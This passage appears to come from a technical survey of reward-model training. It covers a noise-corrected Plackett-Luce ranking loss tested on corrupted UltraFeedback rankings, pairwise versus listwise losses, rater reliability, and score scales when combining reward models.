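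The correction doesn't identify which labels are wrong. If d is misplaced at the top, the worst order also starts with d, so the push on d stays at 0.92. The push down on a grows from 0.21 to 0.29. The correction helps later, once the model has started to learn the mistake and scores d highest. The worst order then puts d last, which limits how far d's score can rise.

Wu and colleagues tested the method on UltraFeedback, a dataset with four answers per prompt, after corrupting some of the training rankings. "Near-tie" errors swap the two neighbouring answers with the closest ratings, and "top-rank" errors move a lower-ranked answer to first place. The table gives Kendall's τ on uncorrupted test rankings for an 8-billion-parameter language model.

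| Training labels | Pairwise | Plackett-Luce | Corrected, ρ = 0.05 | Corrected, ρ = 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.316 | 0.362 | 0.347 | 0.340 |
| Near-tie errors in 40% | 0.291 | 0.348 | 0.356 | 0.333 |
| Near-tie errors in 100% | 0.281 | 0.322 | 0.327 | 0.319 |
| Top-rank errors in 40% | 0.302 | 0.321 | 0.329 | 0.293 |
| Top-rank errors in 100% | 0.039 | 0.103 | 0.146 | 0.076 |

With ρ = 0.05, the correction beat ordinary Plackett-Luce in all four noisy conditions, both with the larger model and with a 0.6-billion-parameter one. Most of the gains were small. When 40% of rankings had near-tie errors, the larger model's score rose from 0.348 to 0.356, which means it ordered about 67.8% of pairs correctly instead of 67.4%. The correction made results slightly worse on clean labels, and ρ = 0.10 was worse than no correction in seven of the eight noisy tests. A developer would therefore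 need a set of trustworthy labels to choose ρ.

Plackett-Luce beat the pairwise loss in every row, which counts against the claim by Bailleux and colleagues that pairwise losses are more robust to noise. But the pairwise method compared only a chosen and a rejected answer, so it used less of each ranking. This limitation mattered most when every ranking had the wrong answer on top, because Plackett-Luce could still learn from the order of the other three. With the smaller model, the two losses were about equal except in that case.

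Wu and colleagues trained policies, not reward models, and their scores come from the policy's probabilities, as in *SWEPO*. The formula and the sorting result apply to any set of scores, so a developer could use the corrected loss unchanged for a reward model. The UltraFeedback test is fairly close to reward modelling because it measures how well the scores rank unseen answers. But a reward model starts with a new output layer and may respond differently to noise, so the best value of ρ could differ.

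### Choosing a loss for the data at hand

With one answer per prompt, the loss is usually pointwise. With two, Plackett-Luce is the same as Bradley-Terry, so HelpSteer2-Preference, which has two answers per prompt, can't show whether training on whole lists helps. The choice between pairwise and listwise losses only matters with three or more answers.

More answers help only if the labels rank them reliably. Wu and colleagues also trained policies on new answers that the policies generated and a reward model ranked. They then measured how often GPT-4 preferred the policy's answers to the dataset's preferred answers.

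| Policy size | Two answers | Four answers | Two, corrected | Four, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion (ρ = 0.02) | 7.8% | 5.9% | 10.2% | 10.5% |
| 8 billion (ρ = 0.05) | 25.0% | 23.8% | 27.7% | 28.9% |

Without the correction, going from two to four answers slightly lowered the win rate. With it, four answers were slightly better than two, but two already gave most of the improvement.

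**Reliability of the tiers.** Before choosing a loss, a developer can have several raters grade a sample of answers and count how often they reverse each pair of tiers. If they mostly confuse neighbouring tiers, the developer can drop those pairs or weight them less, as the scaled loss does. With a pointwise loss, the developer can train on the average of several grades. Merging two tiers removes the confusion between them but teaches the model to ignore the difference. That may be acceptable for "good" and "very good" essays, but not for a working program and one that fails a fifth of its tests.

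The helpfulness regression model in HelpSteer2-Preference usually gave scores between 0 and 4, where 4 means perfectly helpful. The Bradley-Terry stage did not preserve this scale, and the final model's scores on RewardBench answers ranged from −33.5 to 2.7. Wang and colleagues therefore recommend the regression model for filtering training data by a fixed threshold, which requires scores that are comparable across prompts. They recommend the more accurate combined model for reinforcement learning. A pointwise term in the loss, as in *Yuanbao-Reranker*, can help one model serve both purposes.

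A common scale also matters when a developer combines several reward models. Paul and colleagues trained separate models for correctness, speed, memory use, readability and security, then merged their weights. The merged model chose the better program 77.1% of the time, compared with 87.9% for a single model trained on all five criteria without being told which one applied. They think the merged model did worse because the Bradley-Terry loss does not fix the scale of the scores, so the separate models had learned very different scales.
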